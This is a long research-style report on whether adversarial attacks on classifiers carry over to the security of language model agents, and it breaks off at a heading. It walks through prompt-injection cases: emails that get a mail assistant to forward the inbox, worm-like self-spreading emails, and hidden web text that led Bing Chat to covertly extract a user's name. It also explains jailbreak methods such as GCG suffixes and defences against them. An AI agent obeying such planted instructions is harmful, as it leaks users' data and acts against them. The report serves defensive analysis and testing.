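# Whether adversarial machine-learning findings on classifiers carry over to the security of language model agents

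## What was shown on classifiers, and how an agent differs

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how machine-learning models behave when somebody chooses their inputs to make them fail. For most of its history the field studied classifiers, which are models that assign an input, such as an image, an email or a file, one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "legitimate". From 2013 on, researchers showed that they could make accurate classifiers give wrong labels by changing the input very slightly. A few years later they showed that they could copy a classifier by sending it queries and recording the answers.

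Most of the security questions now concern language model agents, which work differently from classifiers. A language model takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model reads some results and chooses a tool (a web search, a mail account, a payment system), the software carries out the choice, and the model reads what came back. Agents read a good deal of text that strangers wrote, and people often use what happened to classifiers to argue about how safe that is. How far the classifier findings hold for agents depends a lot on the finding.

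### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. Write x for the original input (for an image, a long list of pixel values), y for its correct label and f for the model. The loss L is a number that is large when the model's answer is far from y; training a model means adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, until the loss is small. The attacker wants the reverse, and looks for a change d that solves

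$$\max_{d}\; L(f(x+d),\,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|d\| \le \epsilon .$$

The limit ε is the perturbation bound. A common choice for images is 8/255, which lets the attacker change each pixel value by at most eight of its 256 brightness levels. The bound stands in for the requirement that the picture still show the same thing. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the problem would be meaningless without some such limit, since replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog is not an attack on a cat detector. Defenders use the same formula. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) puts it inside a minimisation, in which the defender looks for the weights under which the worst permitted change does the least harm.

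Spam filters had faced evasion for years before anyone attacked deep networks. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper they first presented in 2013, described a general method of evasion. The attacker computes the gradient of the classifier's score, which measures how the score responds to each part of the input, and uses it to lower the score while keeping the input within a maximum distance of the starting point. For a realistic test, they attacked a detector of malicious PDF files that counted keywords in the file's structure. Objects are easy to add to a PDF but hard to remove without breaking it, so they allowed only additions and limited the number of keywords added. With the detector set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files, adding 5 to 10 keywords was enough to get malicious files past a linear classifier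 almost every time. The attacks worked nearly as well when the attacker could not see the classifier and instead used a substitute model trained on 100 files that the real detector had labelled.

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label. In one set of pictures, the changes are hard to see even side by side, yet AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled every altered picture an ostrich. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes caused every image to be misclassified, while much stronger random noise, which made the digits barely readable, still left about half of them correctly classified.

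### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple explanation of adversarial examples. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If an attacker changes the input by d, the score changes by w·d, where w is the list of weights. If the attacker can change each input value by at most ε, the most harmful change moves every value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score moves by ε × m × n.

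Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, the average weight has size 0.1, and the attacker moves each input by 0.01. Each input shifts the score by only 0.001 on average, but all the shifts are in the same direction, so the score moves by 1.0, which can easily be enough to change the label. With 10,000 inputs, the same change to each would move the score by 10. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.1, choosing each direction at random typically moves the score of the 1,000-input model by only about 0.03, so a test with random noise is a poor measure of what an attacker can do.

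Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that their designers build them to behave in nearly linear ways because that makes them easier to train. If so, a single gradient calculation should be enough for an attack: take the sign of the gradient of the loss at each input value, and move every value by ε in that direction. They called this the fast gradient sign method. On handwritten digits, with pixel values running from 0 to 1 and ε at 0.25, it drove a simple classifier to an error rate of 99.9% and a stronger network to 89.4%, and the stronger network gave its wrong answers with an average confidence of 97.6%. (A change of 0.25 is not tiny, but these digits are nearly pure black and white and people can still read them.)

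The attack works, but that doesn't show that the explanation is right for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports direct measurements along the line from an image to its adversarial version. The linear explanation predicts that both images lie in the same linear region of the network. They did not, and the network was markedly less linear in the attack direction than in a random one. The argument still holds for linear models, but it is at best an incomplete explanation of deep networks. It also requires inputs that can change by as little as 0.01, and text has none, because an attacker can replace a word but can't shift it slightly.

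The other classifier finding is model extraction, which means recovering a model's parameters or behaviour by querying it. The attacker usually trains a substitute model on the collected questions and answers, as *PRADA* (2018) describes. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) demonstrated extraction against two commercial services, BigML and Amazon, and named three harms: lost fees, exposure of private training data, and help with evading the original model.

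### One turn of an agent

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind attacks its own Gemini models, using a mail assistant as the running example. A user asks the assistant to summarise and categorise the unread emails. Ordinary software combines this request with the developer's standing instructions and the earlier conversation, and passes them to the model as one text. The model cannot fetch mail itself, so it outputs a function call, a line in an agreed format that names a tool and the values to give it. The software recognises the line, runs the tool, and appends the emails to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text and produces either the summary or another function call, which the software carries out.

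An attacker could send one of those emails and include a sentence asking for the contents of the inbox to be sent to an outside address. The user's request, the private emails and the attacker's sentence all reach the model in the same text. Current models do not reliably distinguish instructions they should follow from data they should only process. If the attack succeeds, the model's next output is a function call that forwards the user's mail, and the software executes it like any other.

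Shi and colleagues write this attacker's problem as a formula too:

$$x_{adv}^{*} = \arg\max_{x_{adv}}\; \mathbb{E}_{d_{priv},\,x_{user}}\Big[A\big(M(\text{combine}(x_{user}, d_{priv}, x_{adv})),\, d_{priv}\big)\Big]$$

Here M is the model, x_user the user's request, d_priv the private data and x_adv the text the attacker plants. A equals 1 if the output contains the function call the attacker wants, correctly formatted and with the private data in it, and 0 otherwise. 𝔼 is the average over possible requests and inboxes.

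The most obvious difference from the classifier formula is that ε is gone, because the attacker's email doesn't have to resemble any other email. This helps the attacker, but the averaging makes the attack harder, because someone who attacks an image classifier usually has the exact image, while the sender of a malicious email has to write something that works on an inbox they have never seen, after a request they can only guess at. The attacker now succeeds when the model emits a particular command, whereas the classifier formula counts a wrong label as success and leaves out what happens next. Shi and colleagues assume that the software will execute any such command, and they tested the model without the further safeguards that surround Gemini in Google's products, so their tests measure whether an attack can make the model emit the command, not whether a given user would lose data.

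### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes a prompt that gets the model to break its developer's rules, for instance by putting a request for weapon instructions inside a piece of fiction.

In direct prompt injection, the user types the malicious text. The aim may be any behavior the application's builder did not intend, such as a customer-service bot revealing its hidden instructions. Shi and colleagues treat jailbreaks as one type of direct injection, but Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish jailbreaks, which go against the wishes of the model's designer, from prompt injections, which go against the user's.

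In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content, such as an email, that an agent reads while serving its user. The victim is the user, who made an innocent request, and the attacker may never have had an account on the system. Blocking abusive users is a reasonable response to jailbreaks, but it does not stop this attack.

The concept comes from Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*. They built a small chat application on OpenAI's models and gave it tools to search, open web addresses, read and send email, look up contacts and store notes, all with mock content. One email contained instructions that made the model read the address book and send the same message on, so the text spread from one assistant to the next like a computer worm. In another test, the injected text made the model save part of the attack in its notes. After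 a reset, the model behaved normally until the user asked it to read back the last conversation, which brought the attack back.

They also attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, by putting instructions in a part of a web page that browsers don't display. One instruction was to get the user's real name without raising suspicion, with no advice on how to do it. The model made small talk about the next day's plans, learned that the user was a journalist, and asked whether they wrote under a pen name. At the time, Bing Chat ended a session when a user typed a known jailbreak, but not when similar text came from a web page.

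Greshake and colleagues wrote their attacks in ordinary English, without using gradients, and stressed that such attacks require little skill, money or knowledge of the model compared with earlier attacks on machine-learning systems. Their evidence is a set of demonstrations, without success rates, on models that are now several generations old. Instructions hidden in code comments could steer GitHub's code-completion tool in small examples but lost much of their effect inside larger programs. The demonstrations established that such attacks are possible, and that a model's input has no reliable boundary between text it should follow as instructions and text it should only read.

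### What might carry over

People who reason from classifiers to agents may be claiming that any of four things carries over: the weakness itself, the methods of attack, the defences, or the lessons about testing. One may carry over without the others, so an argument that is sound for one may be worthless for another.

The case for a common weakness is that, in both classifiers and agents, an attacker who controls part of the input can make a trained model produce output its builders did not want. Shi and colleagues trace Gemini's vulnerability back to the papers on adversarial examples by Biggio's and Goodfellow's groups, and add that, by academic consensus, training alone will not remove it. An important difference is that developers train language models to follow plain-language instructions, which is what a planted email contains. Nobody wanted classifiers to respond to adversarial pixel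 patterns, which mean nothing to a person. Shi and colleagues also found that models better at following instructions were in some cases easier to attack, which the linear explanation of adversarial examples gives no reason to expect.

Automated search for attacks may not carry over well from image classifiers to language models. On images, an attacker with white-box access, meaning access to the weights and gradients, can find attacks almost entirely by algorithm. Rando and colleagues argue that for language models the best attacks often come from human experts, and that gradient methods are much less effective on text. The attacks that Greshake's group wrote by hand are consistent with this view.

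Engineers now apply two of the main classifier defences to language models. They train the models on attacks, and they use detectors, which are separate models that label inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. The failures of these defences might carry over as well as the benefits. Some classifier defences also came with mathematical guarantees, but these assume a limit on how much an attacker can change the input, and nobody has managed to state such a limit for an email.

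The lessons about testing seem the most likely to carry over to agents, because they depend least on pixels or gradients. Defences against adversarial examples regularly did well in their inventors' tests but then failed against modest variants of known attacks. The remedy was to test each defence with adaptive attacks, which the tester designs for that defence and keeps adjusting to it.

Researchers say that an adversarial attack "transfers" when an input built against one model also works on another. Szegedy and colleagues took adversarial digits they had made against one small network and fed them to others with different designs and settings. The error rate ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of networks. This report uses "transfer" only for attacks and says that findings "carry over". Otherwise, "classifier attacks transfer to agents" could mean either that the same inputs work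 against both, which an experiment could test, or that agents have a comparable weakness, which is a much looser claim.

### The same problem, or a different one

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, make what looks like the strongest case for continuity between classifiers and language models. They write that jailbreaks and prompt injections are "instances of the exact same adversarial machine learning problems" that researchers have studied for a decade. Their complaint is that researchers had gone back to testing new defences against fixed lists of old attacks. When they attacked twelve of those defences adaptively, most failed. Yet they also conclude that evaluating defences for language models has more in common with computer security than with the adversarial-example literature.

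The two statements conflict less than they first seem to. In both fields, a defence has to survive an opponent who knows how it works, but the fields differ in how one finds that opponent's best attack. On images, algorithms that need little compute beat any human attacker, so researchers could run a strong test by writing some code. In ordinary computer security, people find the best attacks by ingenuity, one target at a time, and language models have so far been more like that. Rando and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with that of Nasr's group (Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr), stress the differences. They argue that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate, and that the field had not even solved the old ones.

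Rando and colleagues also report the view that resisting jailbreaks could be easier than classifying images correctly. An image classifier must label every input correctly, which includes recognizing guacamole and never mistaking a cat for it. A model that resists jailbreaks only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the input. They are unconvinced, since a user can break a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. The argument has little force for agents anyway. Users sometimes want an agent to forward an email, so a rule that always forbids that output won't work.

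*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) breaks more sharply with the classifier tradition. It describes injection in an agent with tools as "an authorization problem, not a content problem." On this view, the main question about the mail assistant is why software let a program that had just read a stranger's message send mail to a stranger's address, and how the message fooled the model is secondary. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues work for a security company, LaunchSafe, and their own experiment is small, but their argument rests mainly on how engineers dealt with older vulnerabilities that mixed commands with data. If this argument is right, the classifier findings are useful for estimating how often a model will be misled, but much less useful for estimating what an attacker gains when it is.

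Their claim is about actions, so it is weaker when there is no separate action to forbid. Greshake and colleagues also got Bing Chat to give false summaries of search results. The user had asked for a summary, the assistant was allowed to write one, and the harm was entirely in the summary's content.

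## Limits on the attacker, and the guarantees that depend on them

The perturbation bound disappears when one moves from classifiers to agents, and much of the precision of the classifier results depended on it.

The bound on the attacker's changes settled what counts as a successful attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, points out that an attacker without limits could even flip bits in the network's weights. With a limit, an attack succeeds if it finds a wrongly labelled input within distance ε of the original, and anyone can check both the label and the distance. The limit also makes a defender's claim refutable. If the defender claims to withstand changes of up to 1.5, a change of 1.4 that flips the label disproves it, while a change of 3 may be worth knowing about but doesn't contradict the claim.

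Researchers measure the distance in several ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so the limit of 8/255 is an ℓ∞ bound. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ0 norm is the number of values changed, regardless of how much each changed. If two defences use the same norm and the same ε, researchers can compare them by a single number, the share of test images that each still labels correctly under the worst permitted change. Nobody can compute that number exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it by attacking the network, and a weak attack makes the defence look better than it is.

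### Attackers who ignore the bound

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that this was a game with little connection to security. They looked for a real product whose attacker would need a change that no person could notice, and found none. They sorted attackers by what actually limits them:

| What limits the attacker | Example from Gilmer and colleagues |
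|---|---|
| Nobody may be able to tell the input from the original | No convincing case |
| The content has to survive | A pirated boxing match, whose viewers put up with cropping |
| The input must not look suspicious | A disguise worn past guards and a face-recognition camera |
| The input has to carry a payload | Spam and malware |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

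Papers on defences often mentioned stop signs that an attacker subtly alters to confuse self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it. These norms also don't capture what people notice. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most images it is a large change in any of the norms.

They also tested the defence from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which at the time nobody had broken on handwritten digits within its ℓ∞ bound of 0.3. They changed only the background of each image, with no limit on the size of the change. The digits were still readable, but the defended model got every one of them wrong. A cruder attack, drawing a random line across the image, typically took six tries to cause an error and required no knowledge of the model.

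According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow's group meant the bounded problem as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate and whose solution might generalise. But the best solutions optimised the toy measure directly and did not seem to help against other attackers.

Carlini and colleagues concede that the bounded attacker is unrealistic but defend the test as necessary, because a model that fails against small changes will "almost certainly" fail against a realistic attacker, who has more options. This argument is sound if the realistic attacker can also make the small changes. Someone who uploads an image file can, but it is less clear that someone painting a stop sign can, because they can't set pixel values one by one.

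The sender of a malicious email can write any text, so an agent that fails when 20 characters are added to an email is certainly vulnerable. An agent that withstands those additions may still fail against an email written from scratch. In the table above, the sender belongs in the bottom row if only the agent will read the message, and in the middle row if the user might open it too.

### A vote among noisy copies

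Unlike a failed attack, a proof can cover every change within the bound, including those nobody has thought of. Randomized smoothing is the best-known way to get such a proof for a large image classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave its exact guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

Take any classifier f. Instead of showing it the image x once, make many copies of x, add fresh random noise to each, and let f label them all. The most common label wins. This vote is a new classifier, g:

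$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The noise η follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, independently for each pixel value. Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same label to every image within an ℓ2 distance R of x, where

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

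Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and, by symmetry, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

Cohen and colleagues prove the guarantee by finding the worst classifier that could have produced those votes. When an attacker shifts the image by d, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, but the old and new clouds overlap, so f's answers on the old cloud limit how many votes the winning label can lose on the new one. They show that the worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, for which the winning label keeps a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖d‖/σ) of the votes. In the example, the label still has at least 91% of the votes after a shift of 0.5 and at least 63% after a shift of 1.0. The guarantee ends at a shift of 1.16, where the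 guaranteed share falls to one half.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.0 lets the attacker change one value over its whole range, or 1,000 values by eight brightness levels each. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has roughly 150,000 values, and even a radius of 1.16, spread evenly over them, changes each by less than one level.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that was too large. This took 110 seconds per image. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, their method labelled 49% of the test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. That share fell to 37% at a radius of 1.0 and 12% at 3.0.

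These figures are modest, but the theorem assumes nothing about how f works and covers all attacks within the radius R. It is also tight, because for any shift longer than R, some classifier would produce the same votes and still change its answer. No analysis of the votes alone could therefore extend the guarantee.

### When the attacker writes the whole page

The theorem assumes an original input x, which existed before the attacker changed it and has a right answer. When an agent shopping for its user reads a web page that the attacker wrote, there is no earlier, harmless version of the page from which to measure the attacker's changes.

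The attacker can replace every word of a 500-word page and then add more, so a radius that counts the words changed from some harmless page would be useful only if it covered every possible page. A model that gives the same output for every possible page ignores what it reads. Likewise, the formula for R makes the radius infinite only when f gives the same label to practically every input.

A user may reasonably want an agent never to take a particular forbidden action, such as paying an unknown account, whatever it has read. Votes on altered copies of one page can't guarantee this for a completely different page. Ordinary software can provide the guarantee by refusing the payment regardless of what the model outputs.

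### Guarantees for prompts

Several groups have built guarantees against jailbreaks, in each case by finding something in the prompt to hold fixed.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker starts with a fixed harmful request, such as one for bomb instructions, and adds up to d tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to get it past a detector. The paper's procedure, erase-and-check, deletes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to d, and runs the detector on the full prompt and each shortened version. It rejects the prompt if the detector flags any version. If the attacker has added no more than d tokens to the end, one of these versions is exactly the original request, so the procedure catches at least as many attacked requests as the detector catches plain ones.

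That share was 92% on 520 harmful requests with the language model Llama 2 as the detector, and 100% on 120 requests with DistilBERT, a small model the team trained for the purpose. On its own, the DistilBERT detector caught every request until an algorithm optimised 12 added tokens against it, after which it caught none. The guarantee takes much more computation when the attacker may scatter tokens through the prompt, because the procedure has to try every combination of deletions. Allowing for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt.

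Kumar and colleagues certify the detector's label on a harmful request that an attacker has padded. The guarantee lapses if the attacker rewords the request. This limit matters more for agents, because an instruction to forward an email looks much the same whether it comes from the user or from an attacker, and a detector may have no reason to flag even the unpadded version. Kumar and colleagues also leave out attacks that make a safe prompt look harmful, reasoning that no user would want their own request rejected. But a third party who can plant text in a company's incoming mail could try to get the agent to reject all of it.

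*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted the noisy vote to language models. It dealt mainly with attacks such as GCG, which uses gradients to find a string of characters, usually gibberish, that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. These strings are fragile, so SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes a set percentage of the characters in each, collects the model's responses, and returns one that agrees with the majority on whether to comply. With more than six copies and random character swaps, GCG's success rate fell from 98% to under 1% on the model Vicuna, and from about half to under 1% on Llama 2. Ordinary performance also fell somewhat. In one setting, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning dropped from 76.7% to 70.3%.

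If each altered copy defeats the attack with probability α, then

$$\Pr[\text{attack fails}] = \sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

With ten copies and α = 0.8, this comes to 99.4%. To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the attacker's string is "k-unstable", meaning that it stops working whenever k or more of its characters change. This guarantee is much weaker than the one for images. Cohen's theorem holds for any attack within the radius, while SmoothLLM's formula applies only to fragile attacks, and an attacker need not choose a fragile one. On Vicuna and GPT-4, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate of PAIR, which rephrases the request in ordinary language.

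Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption and found that it did not hold even for GCG. As they changed more characters, the attack's success rate on Llama 2 fell steeply but never reached zero. For random swaps, their fitted curve levels off at 1.3%. They replace the assumption with a looser one, under which the attack may still succeed with probability ε (unrelated to the perturbation bound) after k changes. They estimate k and ε from the measured curve. For GCG on Llama 2, changing six characters brings the success rate below 5%.

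This describes the attacks they measured more accurately, but the resulting certificate covers only attacks that behave like those. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that the curves may not hold for other attacks or models. They tested only models with seven billion parameters, and they assume the attacker does not adjust the string in response to the defence's random changes while the defence is running.

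In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the prompt into a structural part that the attacker can't change and a payload that the attacker can. They use a vote over copies with parts randomly removed to certify an ℓ0 radius, the number of changes to the payload that the defense is guaranteed to withstand. They report that their method cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. An agent's input has a similar split, since an attacker can write an email the agent reads but can't change the developer's instructions. But the certificate covers a limited number of changes to a starting payload, while an attacker who writes the email controls its entire text. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) is about guarantees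 for conversations of several turns.

### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando and colleagues see the missing bound as part of a larger decline. They claim that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate, and support this by examining six research areas, including prompt injection.

In discussing how to define prompt injection, they write that the attacker's options are unlimited: the text can be anything, it can be hidden inside harmless material, and it can influence the agent gradually over several turns. They conclude that it is inherently difficult to create a standard toy problem for prompt injection comparable to the norm-bounded one for images.

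Searching over text for the worst attack is already difficult, and agents make it harder because an agent may make several tool calls whose intermediate results the researcher never sees. Without a systematic way to find the worst attack, defenders train their models on the attacks they happen to know about.

Evaluating an agent requires a realistic environment with working tools. Many researchers simulate the environment and let another language model judge the outcome, which introduces errors. Companies also change their models without notice, so a result from one month may be impossible to reproduce the next. Rando and colleagues add that few open models work well as agents, but they cite a 2024 benchmark, so this may no longer be true.

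Rando and colleagues' argument is weakest on the definition of success. They argue convincingly that success is hard to define for jailbreaks, because whether an output is "harmful" is a matter of judgement, and people who are not experts in explosives struggle to tell whether bomb instructions would work. But success is easier to define for a prompt injection that tries to make an agent send an email, because the mail server's log shows whether the email went to the attacker's address. Rando and colleagues grant that the goal of a prompt injection is often clear and that researchers can measure success directly, although their summary still lists defining success among the difficulties of prompt injection. The formula that Shi's group used to define success for Gemini is about as definite as a wrong label on an image.

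Image attacks also needed a bound because a large enough change to a picture changes its correct label. Agents often don't need one for this purpose. When a user asks for a summary of their unread mail, nothing a stranger writes in an email can make it correct to send the inbox to that stranger, however far the email is from some original. But when the user tells the agent to do whatever a message asks, or the attacker wants a slanted summary rather than an action, a successful attack is as hard to define as it is for jailbreaks. For theft and unauthorised payments, the attacker's goal is well defined, but there is no limit on the attacker's text and no reliable way to find the most harmful version of it.

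### Four views that Rando's group disputes

Rando and colleagues set out four views that compete with theirs. One is that the problems look harder because researchers have turned to real security instead of inventing more toy problems, such as jailbreaks of a fixed length. Gilmer's group had asked for something like this in 2018. It is a fair description of work on agents, since an attacker can write anything in an email that an agent will read.

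Some researchers think jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than errors caused by adversarial images. They hope to find the directions in a model's internal activity that precede bad behaviour and block them. Rando and colleagues reply that similar methods once seemed to detect adversarial images, until newer attacks got past them.

A third view is that layers of safeguards may lower the chance of failure enough, even if no single layer is secure. Rando and colleagues accept that such layers protect users, but they worry that outsiders can't properly test a complicated and partly secret system. This objection is about secrecy, which a company can reduce by publishing the rules its software enforces and letting people attack them.

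Some people argue that each new generation of models is harder to attack. Rando and colleagues think this may well be true of typical attacks, but they see hardly any improvement against the worst ones. This matters more when a rare success does more harm. A failure rate of one in a thousand that is good enough for rude replies is too high for bank transfers, particularly if the attacker can send a thousand emails.

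They advise researchers who want scientific understanding to work on small, formally defined problems, as the image researchers did. The history that Gilmer and colleagues describe is a reason for caution, because the field got better at its toy problem and at little else. An agent problem could be just as formal without a distance limit on the attacker's changes. For example, the attacker writes one email, with any content, and wins if the software sends the user's data to a given address. This problem leaves out a great deal, but somebody could actually carry out the attack.

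## How attacks are found, and whether they work on other models

On images, finding a harmful change within the bound is close to routine. The standard method is projected gradient descent, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* used both to attack networks and to train them. It repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps and reverses any part of a step that breaks the bound:

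$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_t),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here x_t is the image after t steps and α is the step size. If a pixel value has moved more than ε from the original, the projection Π_ε puts it back at the limit.

Suppose a pixel starts at a brightness of 100, the attack can change it by at most eight levels, and each step changes it by two. If the gradient shows that a brighter pixel would raise the loss, the attack moves the value to 102 and calculates the gradient again. After four steps in the same direction, the value is 108. A fifth would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. If changes to other pixels have reversed the gradient by then, the fifth step lowers the value to 106 instead. Each step updates all the pixels at once, so an attack of forty steps needs only forty gradient calculations.

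The method works well because each step is small enough for the gradient to predict its effect fairly accurately, and because a high enough loss means the label is wrong, which is what the attacker wants. Neither condition holds for text.

### Swapping tokens

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, the attack that SmoothLLM mainly tried to stop. The attacker adds a suffix of 20 tokens to a harmful request and changes only the suffix. The aim is to make the model begin its reply with a chosen sentence, such as "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. The loss is

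$$L = -\log p(\text{target sentence} \mid \text{request} + \text{suffix}),$$

which is zero if the model is certain to begin that way and grows as the sentence becomes less likely.

A token can't change slightly, so GCG can't calculate a gradient for tokens directly. Instead, it represents each token as a list of zeros with a single one at that token's place in the model's vocabulary, and calculates how the loss would respond if each number in the list could change slightly. This gives a rough ranking, for each of the 20 positions, of the tokens that might lower the loss if they replaced the current one.

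For a 20-token suffix, GCG keeps the 256 most promising replacements at each position, which gives 5,120 possible swaps, and picks 512 of them at random. It runs the model on all 512 altered prompts, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and repeats from there. The usual 500 steps take 256,000 evaluations, which Nasr and colleagues give as an example of how much computation these attacks need.

The 512 trials are necessary because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while replacing a token is a large one, so the ranking of swaps can easily be wrong. Testing every swap would take far more computation, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives 640,000 possible swaps at each step.

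GCG worked much better than earlier methods against models whose weights the attacker has. In tests by Zou and colleagues, it made Vicuna output an exact harmful string 88% of the time, compared with 25% for the best earlier method. On Llama 2, the rates were 57% and 3%. The researchers also optimised one suffix on 25 harmful requests at once and tried it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of the new requests with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2.

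Earlier in 2023, a group that included Nicholas Carlini reported that automatic search over text did not produce reliable attacks on models trained to refuse harmful requests. According to Zou and colleagues, that work found models that also accept images easier to attack, and it was often enough to target the first token of the reply. An attacker who controls an image has a task closer to attacking an image classifier, which may matter for agents that work from screenshots.

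### An objective that stands in for the goal

The attacker wants a full answer to the harmful request, but many different answers would do, and no formula covers them all. Zou and colleagues therefore target the opening sentence of the model's reply, on the theory that a model that starts by agreeing will usually continue. The sentence has to be chosen carefully, because if the target were only the word "Sure", a suffix that made the model ignore the request and tell a joke would score well.

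The gap between the text the search optimises for and what the attacker wants is wider for agents. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, adapted GCG to AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated mail, banking, travel and Slack tools and the attacker's text sits in content the agent retrieves. The attacker needs the agent to make a function call with the right values, such as the number of the file to delete. The researchers got better results by optimising for a plain sentence in which the agent agrees to act than by optimising for the call itself, which takes many tokens to write and fails if the format is slightly wrong. They counted an attack as successful only if the simulated files or accounts had changed, so getting the agent to produce the target sentence was not enough.

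Text attacks also face a difficulty that image attacks don't, because the attacker optimises a list of tokens but has to plant ordinary text, which the agent's software may split into different tokens. Hofer and colleagues had to discard every candidate whose tokens changed when converted to text and back.

They then tested whether the gradient helped by running a version of GCG that chose replacement tokens at random but was otherwise unchanged. On the Slack and office tasks, with the small open model Qwen3-4B as the target, the random version succeeded in about 33% of attempts and the gradient version in about 25%. The gap may be due to chance, but nothing suggests that the gradient helped. This fits the view of Rando and colleagues that searching over text this way is close to random search.

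Discrete inputs may not be the only reason agents are hard to attack using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a GCG attack on a detector of malicious files, which consist of discrete bytes. The gradient identified the important places well, and trying more candidates at each step soon stopped helping much. A malware detector is a classifier with a score to push down, so the less precise objective in attacks on agents is probably part of the difficulty.

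### Do real attackers use any of this?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that research on adversarial examples had drifted away from practice. They said there is abundant evidence that real attackers get past machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore given elaborate attacks low priority. Their material includes 100 phishing pages and the entries to a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors.

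*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders can't see such a system's gradients and its operators don't let them send it queries. The paper cites Apruzzese's group for the observation that there is no concrete evidence of anyone ever using gradients to evade one. (Such evidence would be hard to come by, since a victim who finds malicious traffic usually can't tell how its author prepared it.)

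Gradient attacks are a good way to test image classifiers, whether or not criminals use them, because they come close to finding the worst case. The argument for using them on agents is much weaker, because gradient search misses attacks that other methods find. If a defence has been tested only against GCG, a gradient-based attack, its success is weak evidence that it would stop real attackers or the strongest attacks.

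The malware-detector paper suggests modelling a more realistic attacker as someone who runs the same search but picks candidates at random. Hofer and colleagues' random version of GCG worked in roughly this way, and it performed no worse than the version that uses the gradient.

### Language models that write the attacks

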